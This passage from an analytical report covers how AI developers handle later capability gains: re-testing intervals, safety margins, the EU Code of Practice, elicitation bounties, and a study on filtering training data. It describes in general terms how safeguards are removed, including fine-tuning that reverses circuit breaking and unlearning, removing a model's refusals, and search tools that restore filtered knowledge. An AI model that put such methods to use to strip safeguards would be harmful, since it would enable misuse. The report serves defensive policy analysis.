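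Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. A longer wait increases the expected gain G(t), but it can be worthwhile because better elicitation reduces the measurement error E. In the invented example, the extra three months add 2.4 points to G(t), so they are worthwhile only if they reduce E by more than 2.4 points.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold rule. It called for a comprehensive assessment of a new or existing model after either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in dangerous fields, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to estimate the effect of that progress.

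Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible enhancements. If it could not, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. The assessment therefore covered ordinary public progress, but not surprising advances or private methods.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaces the two triggers with Risk Reports every three to six months that cover all its publicly deployed models. An old model is therefore reviewed at least twice a year. However, the report can rely on earlier test results, so a review doesn't have to include a new attempt to draw out more of the model's capabilities.

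Anthropic also promises an extra analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It does not promise one when a new public scaffold makes an old model much stronger. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still depend largely on the company's self-reporting.

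### Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's triggers

Google DeepMind began with similar intervals, aiming in May 2024 to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By February 2025, it was describing an "alert threshold" meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next tests.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) retains this idea in a form close to the calculation above. The margin is the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, and the time until the next assessment determines how wide it should be. Google's testers try to use suitable scaffolds and inference compute, and they may test more often if progress speeds up. Google also recognises that others may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk.

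The weakness is the trigger for the next assessment. Google does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and again for a later version if its capabilities have risen enough to undermine the case for its safety. It checks for such a rise after further post-training. But an outsider's scaffold changes neither the version nor its weights. Google may learn about the scaffold from outside evaluations or by monitoring use, but it has set no deadline for checking.

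If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the critical level, Google's response may include shrinking the margin by moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if better evidence shows that the old threshold was too cautious, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google moved it for that reason or to make room for its next release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of the twelve company policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first version, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. Version 2, from April 2025, puts more weight on changes in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model or publishing its weights. Both changes make large later gains possible, so it makes sense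 to test before making them, but a customer can write a better scaffold without either change.

### How the frameworks scored

The December 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its starting principle was that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. It also treated better scaffolds as a reason to update safeguards, even when the model had not changed.

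Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%. The median was 17% for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes monitoring whether safeguards still work. These scores cover much more than later capability gains, and they measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

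In their frameworks, companies often promised to act "as appropriate" without specifying what would count as a reason to act. This vagueness matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a broken promise to test again "when appropriate" is much harder to prove than a broken promise to test every six months.

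### The EU Code of Practice and modified models

In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the code requires evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and protection against theft. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), these duties also apply when the developer releases such a model under an open licence.

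The code also requires a safety margin that covers capability improvements after the assessment and capabilities the tests failed to bring out. These are G(t) and E in the calculation above. The code gives no figure for either, so each developer makes its own estimates, which the EU's AI Office can question.

Under the code, developers have to update their report to the AI Office if further training, new tools or more inference compute materially changes what a model can do. For their most capable models, they generally have to do so at least every six months. The code therefore covers gains made without changing the weights. But the duty to update depends on the developer having grounds to believe that something has changed, and the developer of an open-weight model may never hear about a private scaffold.

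A person or company that modifies someone else's model can become its legal provider and take on a provider's duties. Tse and colleagues explain that this happens when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that using more than a third as much computing as the original training is a simple indicator of such a change.

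That indicator would miss most cheap changes, including the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think and the removal of GLM-5.3's refusals. A modifier who stays below the threshold may not count as a provider, and a criminal who trains a model in secret will not register as one. The original developer can neither see nor undo the change. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

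### Paying outsiders to find better methods

Companies already pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, which tests whether safeguards hold. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic lists such bounties among its protections and aims to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. An elicitation bounty would instead reward people for getting more ability out of a model, ideally one whose refusals the developer had already disabled.

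In November 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered bounties for new evaluations and for agent scaffolds that would help it measure dangerous capabilities. A developer could run a similar programme for each released model and pay anyone who beat the best known score within a fixed budget. It would have to use hidden tasks for the final score so that entrants could not tune their methods to the test.

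The size of the prize determines which methods people will look for. If a search costs $5,000 and has a 5% chance of success, nobody who cares only about money will try for less than $100,000. A modest prize may attract someone who already has a good scaffold, but it won't pay for months of reinforcement learning. Unless the developer knows how many capable people tried, an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that no better method exists.

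A bounty could reveal methods that would otherwise stay private, so people would learn sooner that a model had crossed a danger threshold. But a successful entry may be dangerous, so participants would have to work on harmless substitute tasks and submit their methods confidentially. If the model is hosted, the developer can strengthen its safeguards before the method spreads. If the weights are open, the bounty gives defenders a warning, but the method remains a risk as long as someone might leak it or discover it independently.

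### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Safety margins and repeated tests don't change the model, but developers can also try to make its weights harder to improve in dangerous ways. They usually add safeguards after pre-training, when the model already has the knowledge they want to keep from users. A team from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI tried to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge.

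In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data. They used harmless but related knowledge as a proxy for dangerous information.

1. A language model drew up a list of warning terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched the training data for these terms. Nearly 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two and went straight through.
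3. In the two-stage version, a small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reviewed the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be on the unwanted subject. A stricter version skipped this step and removed every document that the term search had caught.
4. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

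The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the unwanted subject, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. In each step, the training program processed 16 passages of text and then adjusted the weights. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, by more than ten times the margin of the best existing safeguards added after training.

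#### Why later safeguards come off so easily

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects. Before anyone modified the models, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it soon failed when the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The same training did not bring back the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

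A likely explanation is that later training mostly hides knowledge the model learned in pre-training, and a little more training can expose it again. Consistent with this, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a group of methods that try to remove knowledge from a trained model.

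People who design safeguards against changes to a model's weights often report much greater resistance than outside researchers find. Casper and colleagues found that methods said to withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples lasted at most several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. When a safeguard did last longer, the model usually lost general knowledge or fluency. Developers should therefore put little trust in a claim of tamper resistance until an independent team has tried to break the safeguard.

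#### How much resistance 10,000 steps provides

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Even at $4 per chip-hour, that would cost $136. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number the model processed in its original training. A fine-tuning run equal to 1% of the original training would use 18 times as many. The experiment shows that the filtered models can withstand a small training run, but it doesn't show whether they could withstand a large one.

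O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the training material may be a bigger obstacle. The documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

Their models were also small base models, weaker than other open models of similar size. The tests measured factual knowledge, not whether someone could carry out a dangerous project. Whether filtering works also seems to depend on how it is done, since OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had little measurable effect.

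#### How a search tool gives the knowledge back

A model trained on filtered data can still use the knowledge that was removed if it appears in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A search tool can supply the same kind of text, so a scaffold can restore some of what the filter removed without changing the weights.

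Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but fine-tuning removed this protection. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the answer is easy to find, because a person could search for it directly. This is persuasive for a single fact in a single paper, but less so if the person would not know what to look for or how to combine several papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, so a model that is ignorant of a field may also search worse than one trained in it. When they wrote, they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

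#### Where filtering can work

Filtering works best when the unwanted ability depends on specific knowledge found in a small share of the training data. It does much less to prevent general tendencies, such as offensive language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It may also work poorly against hacking, because people use the same programming knowledge to write, repair and attack software. Casper and colleagues consider this an open problem.

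Even so, filtering training data has gained wide support as a defence for open weights. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes curating and filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### The open-weight framework of November 2026

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for developers of open-weight models whose capabilities approach or match the frontier. It is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

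The main recommendation, which follows from the margin calculation, is that developers should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because they cannot rely on monitoring or account bans after release. They should also judge the model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights through fine-tuning.

Developers have rarely run the tests this would require. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release.

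The framework sorts models into three zones. A green model can go straight to open release if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions. A yellow model needs restricted or gradual release, for example to vetted researchers first. A red model stays unreleased until it passes a new evaluation. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, only measures outside the developer's control remain, such as better defences and action by the platforms that distribute models.

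Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after a material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use, agent capabilities or form of release. But they don't specify how much lower the open-weight threshold should be, so two developers could follow the framework and use very different margins.

The recommendation to evaluate releases well below the frontier more lightly is less convincing. It is based partly on the idea that such a model may add little to what people can already do. Lighter evaluation saves effort, but developers would then know least about the models that later methods have the most time to improve. A model's distance from the frontier also measures only how it compares with other models, not how far it is from a danger threshold.

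Under the framework, the acceptable level of risk can also depend on how well a society can withstand harm. That makes sense for a service offered in one country, but people in any country can download a released model, so its developer would have to plan for the least prepared country.

Gradual release can help if the early stage lasts long enough. In the invented example, half of the 20 points of later gain appear in the first year. A developer that hosted the model for a year before publishing the weights would have seen those 10 points rather than guessing them, and could still decide against publication. The framework cites GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks, as an example of staged release. In the invented example, two weeks would have revealed about half a point. Hosting also reveals little about the effects of further training, because few outsiders can train a model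 before they have its weights.

### Which later gains each measure covers

| Measure | Better prompts, tools and scaffolds | More or cheaper inference compute | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | As far as the forecast is right | As far as the forecast is right | Hardest to forecast, with jumps as large as GLM-5.3's |
| Repeated tests of a hosted model | Public methods, if testers try them | Yes, if testers raise their budget | Training by the provider or through its fine-tuning service |
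| Repeated tests of an open-weight model | Warning only | Warning only | Warning only |
| Elicitation bounty | Yes, for methods that people choose to submit | Only up to the budget in the rules | Cheap fine-tuning |
| Safeguards added after pre-training | Until someone gets past them | Until someone gets past them | Very little |
| Filtered training data | Missing knowledge, unless a tool supplies it | Missing knowledge | Small runs on the missing subject |
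| A long hosted stage before open release | Methods found during that stage | Prices and budgets during that stage | Very little |

Some of these measures can reduce the margin a developer needs. If filtering cut the total later gain in the example from 20 points to 12, the margin for open weights would fall from 28 to 20, and the developer could publish a model that scored up to 40 instead of 32. The developer would first have to show that filtering still worked when the model had search tools and after training runs much larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

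Filtering training data may work in biology, where much of the danger depends on specialised knowledge, but it offers less protection in hacking. GLM-5.3's gain in hacking ability over GLM-5.2 came from further training, so hosted tests and cheap bounties would not have revealed it. A developer that publishes a model with strong programming skills therefore depends mainly on its safety margin. The best way to set that margin is to further train a copy before release, with as much effort as a well-funded competitor would later use.
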